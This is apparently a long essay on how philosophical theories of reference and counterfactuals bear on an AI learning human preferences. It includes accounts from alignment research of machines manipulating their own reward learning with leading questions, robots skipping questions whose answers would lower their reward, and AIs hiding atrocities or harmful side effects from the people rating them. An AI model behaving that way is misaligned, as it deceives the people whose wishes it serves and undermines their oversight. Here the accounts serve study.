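The philosopher W. V. Quine described a similar problem in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist studying an unknown language hears a speaker say "gavagai" when a rabbit appears. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the word might instead refer to brief stages in a rabbit's life, or to parts still attached to a rabbit. All three are present whenever a rabbit is, so the speaker would agree to "gavagai?" in the same situations on any of these readings. Quine says, in a passage reproduced in *Quine's Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge*, that a linguist who chooses "rabbit" assumes the speaker is like us in having a short word for rabbits and none for their stages or parts. According to Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, Quine concluded that there is no fact of the matter about which of these the word refers to.

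Armstrong replies that more observations will rule out some readings of "gavagai", such as "there will be a storm tonight", because rabbits sometimes appear on calm days. Perhaps nothing in the speaker's normal life could distinguish "rabbit" from "attached rabbit part", in which case Armstrong treats the two as synonyms and sees no need to choose. An interpreter could still check whether brain activity for "part of an animal" accompanies the thought, which would show how the speaker's concepts are connected but wouldn't change what the thought predicts. The two readings might differ in a very unusual situation, but we couldn't be sure whether the speaker's use of the word there reflected what they had meant all along or extended it to a new case.

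Other philosophers have looked for ordinary evidence that would separate the candidate meanings. Williams cites proposed counterexamples by Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor. One kind of test combines words. If "gavagai" means an attached rabbit part, then "white gavagai" should apply to the white foot of a brown rabbit, and the speaker will presumably say that it doesn't. Someone could save the odd translation by translating the word for "white" as "part of a white animal". Each such change makes the translation more complicated, so it does worse under Armstrong's penalty.

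A linguist, who only watches and asks, can reasonably treat the readings as synonyms, but doing so is riskier for a machine that acts. Someone who wants a rabbit for dinner will be satisfied on any of the three readings. But if they want more rabbits next year, a machine that understood "rabbits" as rabbit stages might keep one old rabbit alive longer, since every extra day adds more stages. Asking the speaker one question would prevent this, if the machine realised it needed to ask.

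### Exchanging everyone's referents

Hilary Putnam's permutation argument goes further by changing the reference of every word at once. An example is a world with only three people: Alma, Ben and Cora. Only Alma is rich, and the only loan is from her to Ben. An interpreter takes "Alma" to refer to Ben, "Ben" to Cora, and "Cora" to Alma, then adjusts the reference of the other words to match.

| Word | Ordinary reading | Permuted reading |
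|---|---|---|
| "Alma" | Alma | Ben |
| "Ben" | Ben | Cora |
| "Cora" | Cora | Alma |
| "is rich" | applies only to Alma | applies only to Ben |
| "lent money to" | applies only to Alma and Ben, in that order | applies only to Ben and Cora, in that order |

"Alma is rich" is true on both readings, because on the second "Alma" refers to Ben and "is rich" applies to Ben. "Cora is rich" is false on both. The same method works for any exchange π. Each name that referred to a now refers to π(a), and each predicate applies to π(a) exactly when it used to apply to a. Every sentence then keeps its truth value, so an interpreter who knew only which sentences were true could not choose between the readings.

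PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* explains that Putnam did not believe reference is so indeterminate. He was trying to show that his opponents, the metaphysical realists, were committed to this absurd result. On their view, even a theory that passed every possible test might still be false.

Whether the permutation matters to a preference learner depends on how the interpreter applies it to situations that haven't happened. Suppose someone thinks "I wish Cora was rich". On the permuted reading, "Cora" refers to Alma. If the interpreter applies the permutation in every possible world, Alma counts as "rich" exactly when Cora has money, so the machine has to give Cora money to grant the wish. Each word has a bizarre referent, but the whole thought still ranks possible worlds correctly, which is all Armstrong's partial preferences require.

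A different permuted reading would be harmful. Suppose Ben happens to live nearest to the well, and the interpreter takes "is rich" to mean "lives nearest to the well". This also applies only to Ben, so the interpreter gets the right answer about who is currently "rich". But to grant the wish, the machine would move Alma into the house by the well. If Ben moved house while people went on saying "Alma is rich", this reading would fail, and the interpreter would need a more contrived one. Observation can therefore make the rival readings less plausible but can't eliminate all of them.

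### Natural properties

Lewis (1984) argued in *Putnam's Paradox* that Putnam had refuted only the theory that our words refer to whatever would make our beliefs true. That theory works when we add a few words to a language. A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, because the words in that description already have referents. But if every word got its referent this way at once, almost any consistent theory would be true of almost any world with enough things in it. Something other than our beliefs must therefore constrain reference.

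Putnam answered that any such constraint would be "just more theory", and that an interpreter could reinterpret the words stating it. Lewis replied that the referents must satisfy the constraint itself, not merely make its description come out true. For example, if a machine's program penalises long definitions, the penalty affects which readings the machine chooses, however anyone interprets the word "long".

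Lewis's own constraint is that some things and classes are more eligible to be referents than others because they reflect real similarities in nature. He ranks the class of silver things above the class of metal things, then green things, then "grue" things. "Grue" is a term philosophers invented that applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in those terms. The correct interpretation strikes the best balance between natural referents and true beliefs.

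Lewis's measure of eligibility is much like Armstrong's complexity penalty, with complexity measured in the vocabulary of physics. It should exclude the list of waterfall states, but it does little to separate "is rich" from "lives nearest to the well", since both are far from physics. Lewis admits in a footnote that rabbit stages and attached rabbit parts seem hardly less eligible than rabbits.

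Naturalness can also favor the wrong referent. In *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, Chalmers discusses an extreme case he attributes to John Hawthorne. A rectangle is a simpler shape than Europe, so if naturalness could override everything speakers believe, "Europe" might refer to a rectangular area, and almost everyone would be wrong about its borders. Chalmers thinks naturalness matters where speakers treat it as important. Speakers who are told about fool's gold judge that "gold" refers only to the element. They don't require such a natural referent for "weight"; if they did, it would presumably refer to mass.

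Chalmers's approach suits preference learning better because it defers to the judgments of informed, reflective speakers. Someone who wants to lose weight would not be satisfied with a trip to the Moon, where they would weigh about a sixth as much, so mass, the more natural property, is a better reading of their wish than weight. But losing a leg would reduce their mass, and that wouldn't satisfy them either. An interpreter can learn both facts by describing the cases and asking. Chalmers accepts that something besides speakers' beliefs must first link their words to those beliefs, and suggests the way people reason with a term as one candidate. This is close to Armstrong's advice to find a person's concepts through their names and ordinary use.

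### Causal history

Many philosophers would look for the missing constraint in the causes of a word or thought. Saul Kripke imagined that a man called Schmidt had proved the incompleteness theorem and that Kurt Gödel had stolen it. Someone whose only belief about Gödel is that he proved the theorem would still refer to Gödel, not Schmidt, because their use of the name goes back through other speakers to Gödel.

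Putnam made a similar argument about substances. He imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, which he called XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. A person on Earth and their counterpart on Twin Earth could have been in the same psychological state, yet one's "water" referred to H₂O and the other's to XYZ. If Putnam is right, even a perfect brain scan would not show what a thought refers to without information about the person's surroundings.

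The AI safety researcher Charlie Steiner made the same point with a thermostat. Its metal spring opens and closes a switch, but to say what it is trying to do to the room, one must know whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. The answer also depends on which surroundings are considered. Steiner suggests that a superintelligence might conclude that people value nutritious food if it first met them in their ancestral environment, but that they value pleasurable brain states if it first met someone whose pleasure centres were wired to a machine.

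Causal history is a good guide when someone cares about a particular individual. A person who wants to see their sister does not want to see an exact copy of her. Causal history may be too strict for substances. A thirsty visitor from Earth who asked for water on Twin Earth would probably be happy with a glass of XYZ if it quenched their thirst, even though their word "water" doesn't refer to XYZ. Relying on causal history can also make a wish too easy to grant. Lewis discusses a brain that has always lived in a vat, connected to a computer that simulates its surroundings. On a causal theory, the brain's word "Vienna" refers to part of the computer program, so a machine could apparently grant its wish to see Vienna without letting it out of the vat.

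Lewis thought that causal theories often work, but not always. When they do, he preferred to say that the speaker's own description includes the cause, as in "the person from whom I got the name 'Gödel'". A machine could then learn from the speaker when causes matter. But this account relies on descriptions again, and Putnam had shown that descriptions alone are not enough to pick out a referent.

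### Charity and the intentional stance

Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, defines *interpretationism* as the view that the best theory of what a speaker's language means fixes the facts about meaning. In Donald Davidson's version, the interpreter follows a principle of charity and interprets people so that their beliefs are mostly true and reasonable. Quine's linguist applies this principle from the start by assuming that the speaker can recognise a rabbit.

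Charity alone can't solve Putnam's problem, because a permuted reading makes the same sentences true. Williams says that arguments of this kind could leave no fact about whether "London" refers to London or Sydney. Williams considers this a difficulty for interpretationism in particular and examines whether simplicity could exclude the rival readings, but doesn't claim to have solved the puzzle. Too much charity is also a problem. Lewis jokes about a theorist who dismisses a counterexample because he intended his words to have none. An equally generous preference learner would interpret every mistake as a success, and could end up modeling people as "fully rational", as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

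In Dennett's intentional stance, an interpretation is good if it predicts well. Steiner argues in *The artificial intentional stance* that an AI can't learn to interpret people as we do by maximising predictive power. Suppose you want to eat a strawberry. A designer might let the AI model the world in whatever way predicts best, then add a rule that you are an agent with desires. But the strawberry you want is something to pick, buy and eat, and the AI might represent it only as biochemistry. The AI therefore needs a human-style model of the strawberry and of eating, as well as of you. Training it to predict well instead pushes it towards finer physical detail. Steiner doubts that rewarding efficiency would fix this, since people's psychological models have changed over history and no single model is uniquely efficient. The AI would have to learn from people how they interpret each other.

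A commenter on *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, also by Steiner, thought this too pessimistic. The commenter argued that a visitor to a foreign country can learn what the locals value, even though people's brains encode the world differently. If the worry is that the AI will generalise badly, the commenter added, machine learning researchers are working on that anyway. Steiner answered that training data alone never determines how a system generalises, so designers must still supply information about which generalisation people want.

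### Preferences that exist only in a model

In reply to the 2019 agenda, Steiner went further and argued that humans are clusters of atoms, which have preferences only when someone describes them at a suitable level of abstraction. On this view, the utility function that Armstrong wants to construct exists in the AI's model of the person, not in the person. Once designers have chosen a model and a learning procedure, there are no further "actual preferences" for the AI to check its answer against. *The AI is the model* adds that there is no single correct level of abstraction.

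Armstrong replied that this was one reason he spoke of "synthesising" a utility function instead of learning one. But he suggested the weaker claim that people have no *consistent* preferences. Someone who wants both to save money and to spend it has inconsistent preferences, but each preference could still be a fact about them.

In a discussion of another proposal, a researcher raised the objection to Steiner that brain states are real beliefs and desires if they play the right role in explaining what a person does. Steiner asked who the explanation was for. A being that could calculate the path of every atom would predict people perfectly without mentioning beliefs or desires. Steiner would want to tell such a being to "model me according to my own standards for intentionality".

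That suggests defining "correct" grounding as an interpretation that meets the person's own standards for how others should understand them, which doesn't require a hidden fact about reference. The waterfall fails because no guard would accept it as what they had in mind, and the house by the well fails for the same reason. This definition is circular, since the machine has to interpret the person to find out what their standards are. Children learning to talk face the same circularity and mostly manage, partly because people complain when they are misunderstood.

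But for some pairs of readings, a person's standards may not determine which is correct. Steiner gives the example of wanting to stay healthy. With today's technology, someone who wants health in the abstract and someone who wants their organs to fit a detailed description of healthy ones might make the same choices. With better technology, the first might be happy to become a cyborg, while the second would refuse. The commenter proposed that the machine should find cases where the reasonable readings disagree and ask about them. Steiner worried that people's answers about such remote cases would be unreliable, partly because people want to protect their self-image. And someone who has never thought about becoming a cyborg may form a view only because the machine asked, in which case neither reading of "healthy" was correct before the question.

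## What do thoughts about imagined situations refer to?

At any given moment, a person has only one or a few partial models in mind. Someone deciding whether to run home is probably not thinking about their savings, politics or taste in music, though they could give an opinion on any of these if a friend asked. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong borrows the researcher Wei Dai's comparison to translators, who know a great deal that they can't recall by introspection and that comes to mind only when they have something to translate. Most of the preferences a machine has to learn therefore belong to thoughts the person has not had yet.

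Many of those thoughts would be about situations that don't exist, which makes them harder to ground. An observer can check a guard's belief about an intruder by looking in the greenhouse, but a speaker who says "if I were rich" has no wealth to compare the thought with. The word "rich" can get its meaning from people who are rich, but something else has to determine the rest of the imagined situation.

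### What "if I were rich" leaves open

A person's thought of being rich doesn't include how they got the money, how long they have had it, or whether everyone else is rich too. If they inherited it, a parent may have died, and if they earned it, they may have spent twenty years in a job they hated. Someone rich from birth would probably have gone to a different school and made different friends. Whether everyone else is rich affects what the money can buy. These are background variables, but the person can't assume they all keep their actual values, because becoming rich would change some of them.

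It is also unclear who "I" refers to in an imagined situation. Someone who says "If I were you, I'd buy the blue dress" is imagining the other person's position while keeping their own taste, since otherwise they would only be predicting what the other person will buy. Kauf argues in *Counteridenticals and dream reports* that such sentences are best analysed like dream reports, and represents both with centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world paired with an individual in it, whose point of view it represents. Similarly, someone who imagines being rich may be picturing their present self with more money or the person that a life of wealth would have made them, and these two people might want different things.

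### The closest possible worlds

The most popular philosophical account of "if" thoughts like this one comes from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains, it arranges possible worlds by how close they are to the actual one. "If A were the case, C would be the case" is then true when

C is true in all the closest worlds where A is true.

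When we consider what would happen if a glass fell, we ignore worlds where bubble wrap suddenly appears around it, because those worlds differ more from ours than worlds where it just falls do.

This explains why extra details can reverse a judgement. "If I were an Olympic athlete, I would have won the race" may be true. It becomes false if we add that I had a broken leg, and true again if we add that I was racing snails, because each addition changes which worlds are closest. So even if someone would enjoy being rich, a machine can't infer that they would also enjoy being rich and famous.

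It is harder to say what makes a world close. Lewis first suggested overall similarity, but Kit Fine gave a counterexample. It seems true that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles is much more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replied in 1979 that the closest worlds are those that, in order of priority, avoid large violations of the laws of nature, match actual events exactly over as much time and space as possible, and avoid small violations. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing. The short circuit requires an additional small violation and gains only approximate similarity, so the world with the war is closer.

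By these standards, the closest worlds where someone is rich probably match actual history until recently and then differ in something small, such as the winning lottery numbers. The person has the same friends and lives in the same economy. This conveniently excludes a world where everyone's bank balance is ten times larger, because that would require many changes at once. But it also excludes what many people have in mind when they daydream about being rich, such as having built a successful company.

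What seems true of an imagined situation can depend on context. Quine's example is Caesar in charge during the Korean War. We could say that he would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults. The first sounds right in a conversation about his brutality, and the second in one about his weapons. A private thought has no conversation around it, so a machine interpreting it would have to consider what else the person was thinking. In *Desire*, Blumberg and Hawthorne similarly propose that whether someone wants something depends on a set of alternatives that the context supplies. "I want to be rich" may be about luxury after a visit to a wealthy friend, and about security after a letter from the landlord.

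### Using the person's own model

Another approach, interventionist semantics, replaces closeness with a causal model, which consists of variables and equations for how some of them depend on others. To evaluate "if I were rich", one removes the links from the causes of wealth, sets wealth to "high", and recalculates only the variables that depend on it. This seems closer to what people do when they imagine things. Removing the links means nobody has to decide where the money came from. *A theory of bouletic reasoning* also suggests that people understand the word "want" by mentally simulating hypothetical alternatives, and two experiments supported its predictions.

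The difficulty is that the machine needs the right equations. It needs those in the person's mental model to work out what they were imagining, and those in a more accurate model to predict what they would get. For example, if the person's model has no link from wealth to their friends' resentment, then the friends behave as before in the situation they imagine. A more accurate model might predict that the friends leave.

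Blumberg (2021), in *Wishing, Decision Theory, and Two-Dimensional Content*, gives a more extreme case. Bill finds muddy footprints, an open safe and no silverware, and concludes that someone has robbed him. In fact his partner took the silver out to clean it, and Bill left the footprints himself. Bill wishes that the person who robbed him had never robbed anyone. The wish can't be about the actual robber, since there isn't one. It can't be for a world that contains a person who both robbed Bill and never robbed anyone, because that is a contradiction. Blumberg's solution is to evaluate the description in one world and the wish in another. For each world w that fits Bill's beliefs, the wish picks out

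{v : whoever robbed Bill in w never robs anyone in v}.

These are worlds where whoever is the robber in w, whether Joe or Steve, never robs anyone. A machine would therefore have to start from the world as Bill believes it to be, because the actual world contains nothing for the wish to refer to.

Blumberg also shows that a wish can cover several outcomes at once. Sue thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that her house, worth $1,000,000, will burn down. Insurance would have cost $100, but she forgot to buy it, and now she wishes she had. In the most likely version of what she imagines, the house doesn't burn down and she has wasted $100. To explain her wish, Blumberg takes each world Sue considers possible and moves its probability to the most similar world where she bought insurance. The chance of a fire stays at 1 in 1,000. If the policy covers everything, her expected loss is $100 with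 insurance and $1,000 without it, so the wish makes sense. A machine that considered only the most likely outcome would misinterpret her wish.

### One-step hypotheticals

These accounts apply to thoughts people actually have. For the others, Armstrong proposes *one-step hypotheticals*. A hypothetical, in his sense, is a short event that would make a person use a mental model and pass judgement within it. A friend might ask a question, or something on television might catch the person's attention. The person doesn't have to answer, only to think. Each possible event h at a given time then leads to a pair

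h → (M, J),

where M is the model the event evokes and J is the judgement, including how strong it is. A separate function maps the states described in M to sets of possible worlds. That function is the grounding step, and a hypothetical thought needs it as much as an actual one.

Armstrong wants each event to be brief and the first of its kind in a short period, perhaps a week, so that it changes the person as little as possible. He also wants to include new questions, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers discovered a living tribe. He asks how people would react on first meeting the problem, not what they would think if they were wiser. A machine couldn't ask anyone all these questions, so it would have to estimate the reactions.

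In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) imagines asking someone how much they would pay for a small violin. The answers average about 5.5, but they vary with the time of day and with whether the questioner accurately calls the violin "handmade". A machine could take the average. It could also ask whether the person's evening self represents them better, or whether they really value handmade things or just like the word. In practice, it could ask only one or two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed. It would therefore have to learn from other purchases how the time of day and the wording affect this person, and correct a single answer accordingly.

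A commenter asked why the later answers should count as tainted, since people's opinions usually improve when they think for longer. The objection seems right for a question like the price of a violin. Armstrong's preference for first reactions makes more sense if the goal is to record what someone wants now, before anyone can persuade them.

### Simple and composite preferences

Some questions bring to mind much more than one comparison. Armstrong's example concerns the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris, which threatened a relic said to be part of the True Cross. The question is whether ten firefighters should go in if they could save the relic, but with a 10% chance that all of them would die.

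One person might answer at once that no object with merely sentimental value is worth a human life. Another might answer that millions have worshipped the relic, so saving it would justify even ten deaths. Each of these is a *simple* partial preference, with one model and one comparison. Armstrong takes longer to answer. He doesn't believe the relic is from the True Cross, but he values it as a medieval artefact and cares about the people who would miss it. He doesn't particularly miss historical objects that were destroyed in the past, though. He treats a 10% chance of ten deaths as similar to one certain death. He also considers that firefighters accept such risks, but are probably young and have many years to lose. He decides that the relic is not worth the risk, and would change his mind if the risk were lower or the object more valuable.

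Armstrong calls this answer *composite*. It is a collection of partial preferences joined by a chain of reasoning, and the choice of what to consider reflects a further preference about how to decide. If the machine recorded only "no", it would group him with the first person and get his view wrong if the risk fell from 10% to 0.1%. It also needs the separate parts to identify what the thought was about, since "the relic" was a medieval artefact to him and a sacred object to many worshippers.

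### Conscious plants and poorer selves

One-step hypotheticals can also be about heaven and hell, or about what to do if plants were conscious. Armstrong would give these answers less weight, even when the person feels certain, because the situations are unfamiliar and the connotations that normally give a word its meaning may no longer go together. A conscious plant might not be a plant in the sense the person understands. In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, he adds that a machine should initially treat such situations as slightly bad, although other preferences could outweigh this. One commenter argued that a machine good at maximising would need this caution anyway, because it would bring about a strange situation that it greatly overrated, whereas underrating one would mean only a missed opportunity.

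Less exotic situations can be ambiguous too. *Models of preferences in distant situations* describes someone, X, who says, "If I were poor, I would prioritise saving over consumption," but who would actually prioritise consumption. X might also say that they would ask their personal accountant for advice, but Armstrong discards that answer because it rests on a mistake about being poor. He finds it harder to choose between saving and consumption. X currently thinks they would prioritise saving, but a poorer X might resent having to live by that. Prioritising consumption is a preference X doesn't have and may never have. It could also depend on whether X became poor through medical bills, alcoholism or a bad investment, and a machine could influence which of these happened.

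The ambiguity about "I" matters in practice here because X is now judging poverty without being poor, while the poorer X would judge it from experience. Armstrong doesn't choose either judgment as the true preference, and expects a good procedure for combining preferences to reach an acceptable result either way. That may be true of a savings plan, but he hasn't shown it for choices where the two selves disagree strongly.

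### Does asking create the preference?

A commenter on Armstrong's work objected that mental models may not exist before someone asks about them. When offered tea or coffee, the commenter has no model or preference beforehand and invents them in response to the question. The invented model might contain a large coffee and a small tea, but a different wording might have produced different cups. Armstrong replied that the person may already have tastes, a general liking for pleasure, and views about how to make future choices, and that these could determine the preference.

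A lot of evidence supports the commenter's side. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review research showing that people often assemble preferences on the spot, and conclude that asking about a preference is itself an intervention. They mention that people view a medical treatment more favourably when its description gives survival rates instead of death rates. In a well-known test of this effect, Barbara McNeil, Amos Tversky and colleagues (1982) asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One group read that 90 of 100 surgery patients survive the operation and 34 are alive after five years, while all 100 radiation patients survive the treatment and 22 are alive after five years. Another group read the same figures stated as deaths. In the first group, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% in the second.

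The form of the question also affects the answer. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) showed 173 students pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and one with a lower chance of a large prize. The students chose between the bets and separately put a price on each. Of these students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. In those cases, a machine that asked which bet they wanted would learn the opposite preference from one that asked what each bet was worth to them.

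Grounding removes some of these contradictions. Someone who prefers a large coffee to a small tea, and a large tea to a small coffee, has two consistent preferences about different drinks. The machine only has to identify which drinks they imagined. Another commenter described wanting an apple rather than an orange today and the reverse tomorrow, and Armstrong similarly answered that such preferences depend on circumstances. But grounding makes the cancer experiment more puzzling. "Ninety survive" and "ten die" describe the same possible worlds, so people who answer differently contradict each other about a single choice, and something other than reference has to determine which answer counts.

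Making a choice can also change what people like. Kanwal and Tran report that people often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially when their initial preference was weak. Part of this change may be an illusion. Keith Chen and Jane Risen (2010) pointed out that ratings are imprecise and that a choice reveals which option someone really preferred. Later ratings can therefore move towards the chosen option even if nobody's preferences have changed.

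One reader, Avturchin, asked Armstrong whether one-step hypotheticals reveal hidden preferences or force people to choose something they will later defend to stay consistent. Armstrong said it was a bit of both. He expects people to contradict themselves more on new questions than on familiar ones, but thinks the pattern of contradictions contains information. He didn't think the later defence mattered, because the questions are hypothetical and nobody has to live with an answer. His reply covers the effects of having answered, but not cases where the imagined question itself creates the view, as with the tea and coffee. In those cases the machine has learned how the person would respond to a certain wording, and its designers must decide whether to call that a preference.

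### A questioner with something to gain

If the wording of a question can shape the answer, it matters who chooses the wording. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, warned that an agent which learns new values while acting on its current ones has a motive to manipulate the learning. A machine rewarded for satisfying whatever preferences it finds will do better if people want things that are easy to provide, so it might ask a leading question such as "Wouldn't you be happy just to stop worrying about the rent?"

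Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse this with a child who asks a parent for career advice and adopts whatever goal the parent names. Becoming a banker is easier, so it gives a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor gives 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can collect 10 by asking the mother. The child has picked a goal, not learned one. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *riggable*. In an *unriggable* process, the average reward function the agent expects to end up with,

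E[R | π],

is the same whatever policy π it follows. Riggable learning can lead to strange behaviour. If asking the mother costs 1 point whichever career is right, the child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1. Yet a child who wanted to be a banker and a child who wanted to be a doctor would both have done better by asking the father.

An agent can still have reason to manipulate an unriggable learning process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to get the reward if the other side wins instead. The process is unriggable because the agent has a 50% chance of wanting white to win either way. But the agent will make the swap, since losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore prefer a stronger condition, *uninfluenceable* learning,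 in which facts about the world determine the reward function and asking only reveals those facts. The child's process would meet this condition if the parents were certain to agree.

They also trained simulated robots on a small grid, with money one step north, a stethoscope one step south, and a penalty of 0.1 per step. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked, but the robot's learning process treated the two careers as equally likely until it asked. The robot learned to go straight to the money without asking. Its expected reward was ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, but its true reward was −0.1 because the right career was doctor. A machine trained this way on human preferences would stop asking people what they wanted whenever it expected the answer to lower its reward.

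Their remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened without the machine's interference. A machine told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. But if the goal depends on what someone *would have* written had nobody switched the machine on, it learns nothing about that goal by writing its own note. On the grid, a robot with such a goal went straight to the stethoscope and earned 0.9. One-step hypotheticals can work similarly, as long as the machine's actions can't affect which questions count or how the person would react to them.

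This remedy relies on the same kind of thought that was hard to ground. The machine has to know which worlds count as ones where nobody switched it on, which depends partly on context. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that defining such a goal may require solving the symbol grounding problem, because even "asking a parent" is meaningless to a machine until someone defines "asking" and "parent".

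### When people imagine the outcome wrongly

People can also be mistaken about how an imagined situation would feel. In his research agenda, Armstrong says that a partial preference about an extreme situation can be factually wrong, and gives the example of the hedonic treadmill, the tendency to return to one's usual level of happiness after a good or bad event. Someone may want to be rich partly because they imagine a lasting satisfaction that they would not feel.

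Psychologists call predictions of one's own feelings *affective forecasting*. Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues (1998) asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after being granted or denied tenure (a permanent academic job). The professors expected to be much happier for several years if they got it. But when the researchers surveyed people who had already been through the decision, those who had got tenure were not reliably happier than those who hadn't. Comparing different people is weaker evidence than following the same people over time, but Gilbert and Wilson found similar exaggeration in predictions about other events, such as romantic break-ups and election results.

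Linda Levine and colleagues (2012) argued that much of this exaggeration came from how researchers asked the question. Participants asked to predict how happy they would feel in general after an event tended to predict how they would feel *about the event*. Afterwards, they reported how they felt in general, so their predictions looked exaggerated because the two answers were about different things. When Levine's group asked about feelings towards the event both times, the predictions were much more accurate. Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that the bias also appears in studies with unambiguous questions. The exaggeration is probably real but smaller than the early studies suggested, and the dispute shows that even trained researchers can misidentify what an imagined feeling is about.

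The evidence on wealth is mixed too. Philip Brickman and colleagues (1978) compared 22 lottery winners with 22 people who hadn't won. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their happiness at 4.00 and the others at 3.82, a difference too small to be reliable with so few people. Erik Lindqvist and colleagues (2020) surveyed a much larger group of Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players, and the difference didn't fade for more than a decade. The effect on their happiness was significantly smaller.

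A machine that treated the wish to be rich as a simple forecasting error would therefore often be wrong. In Armstrong's dating example, the person's reasons were clear, so the machine could ignore the partner and keep the preferences for happiness and respect. But someone who imagines being rich may be picturing cheerful days or a life they can look back on with approval, and will seldom have separated the two. If they meant cheerful days, money would probably disappoint them, and the machine should look for something else that would cheer them up. If they meant a life they would approve of, the Swedish results suggest they were largely right.

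## What if the thing a person values does not exist as they conceive it?

Someone may wrongly expect wealth to make them cheerful, but money at least exists. Other wishes are about things that don't exist. A person who wants their grandmother's ghost to be at peace wants this to be true, not just to believe it. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a machine built to help this person should do.

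*The Pointers Problem*, by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020), uses ghosts to introduce a much broader difficulty. People value the actual state of the world rather than their estimate of it. For example, they want strangers to be happy, not just to look happy. But the things they value, such as people, trees and cars, are objects in their own model of the world. People had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, so the input to those values can't be a complete physical description. Wentworth asks how the input can be the actual state of the world and also consist of objects that may not exist.

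### An agent that never computes its whole model

To set aside human irrationality, Wentworth replaces the person with an idealised Bayesian agent, which holds its beliefs as probabilities and updates them on evidence. The agent has a causal model of the world with variables X, and it chooses the action a that maximises

E[u(X) | do(a)],

the utility it expects if it takes that action. Most of the variables in X are *latent variables*, which the agent infers and never observes directly. A person's eyes receive light and their ears receive vibrations, and from these the person infers rocks, trees and other people. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. Because the utility function u takes latent variables as inputs, the agent may never learn how much utility it actually got. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years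 ago has had a happy life, and never find out.

The agent also evaluates its model "lazily", in the programming sense of computing a variable only when a decision requires it. This lets a small brain hold a model of a very large world, and the part it computes at any one time resembles one of Armstrong's partial models. In a later comment, Wentworth gave the example of a utility function that is a sum over people, f(X₁) + f(X₂) + f(X₃) and so on. If a decision affects only X₃, the agent compares f(X₃) under each option and ignores the rest. Hardly anything most people do predictably affects a random stranger in Mumbai, so they never have to think about the stranger, even if they value the stranger's happiness.

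Behaviour would be an incomplete guide to values even if people made no mistakes, because a person's choices don't show how they value people they can't affect. A reader suggested looking at donations, votes and other small efforts, which would show how a person values some strangers. But a person can care about prisoners in North Korea without having any significant way to help them.

Wentworth defines the *pointers problem* as the question of which variables, or functions of variables, in the world or in another agent's model correspond to the latent variables in a given agent's model, and what "correspond" means. The name comes from the agent's sense that its latent variables point to real things it can learn about. Sometimes they point to nothing, as is probably the case for ghosts and perpetual motion machines. Trees are a more hopeful case, because even an alien with a very different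 model of the world could notice the repeating pattern and realise that examining one tree gives information about others.

Armstrong's 2018 criterion tests a proposed match between an internal variable and an external one. Wentworth is concerned with cases where the machine's model may contain no suitable candidate for such a match.

### Atrocities that nobody notices

Suppose an AI tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one of these worlds, a genocide is happening in a distant country. Unless the AI already knows that this matters, it has no reason to include it in the pictures, so the person ranks that world about as highly as a similar one without the genocide. In a few other worlds, the pictures happen to include news broadcasts about mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. As Wentworth points out, the AI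 may conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

The AI in this example has learned to raise the person's estimate of their utility, E[u(X)], when it should be raising u(X). One possible remedy is to describe the AI's actions to the person and ask them to rank those instead of the pictures. Wentworth thinks this would work for ideal reasoners who had accurate models, unlimited computing power, and exact knowledge of how the AI's actions fit into those models. Real people can't foresee all the effects of an AI's actions, and some actions may not fit into their model at all, just as genetic engineering had no place in premodern people's models.

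It is even hard to say what would make a model accurate. We usually judge a model by how well it predicts what we will see and hear. Here we need to judge it by how well it estimates the latent variables, and nobody can say what it would mean to estimate a ghost's mood accurately if there is no ghost.

### Which model should the machine use?

A machine could adopt the person's own model, in which terms like "ghost" and "happy" have a definite role, but it would also make the person's mistakes. If the person thought bad air caused malaria, the machine would air out rooms and ignore mosquitoes. The machine could instead use its own, more accurate model, but that model lacks the terms in which the person's values are expressed. Wentworth stresses that better engineering can't remove this dilemma, because designers can improve the AI's model but can't choose the human one.

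Some of Wentworth's readers thought a capable AI would understand what people meant. That objection has become stronger since 2020, as language models have improved at interpreting ordinary requests. Wentworth answered that understanding is not enough, because someone also has to direct the AI to act on that understanding. Suppose an AI's training rewards it for getting a person to press a button, and the person promises to press it in return for a fusion generator design. The AI may know exactly what generator the person has in mind and still supply one with side effects that the person will notice only after pressing the button.

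This answer separates two tasks. The AI's model has to contain something that matches the person's concept, and the designers have to identify that thing well enough to build a goal from it. An AI's ability to converse well is evidence that its model contains a match, at least for everyday concepts.

### Several problems under one name

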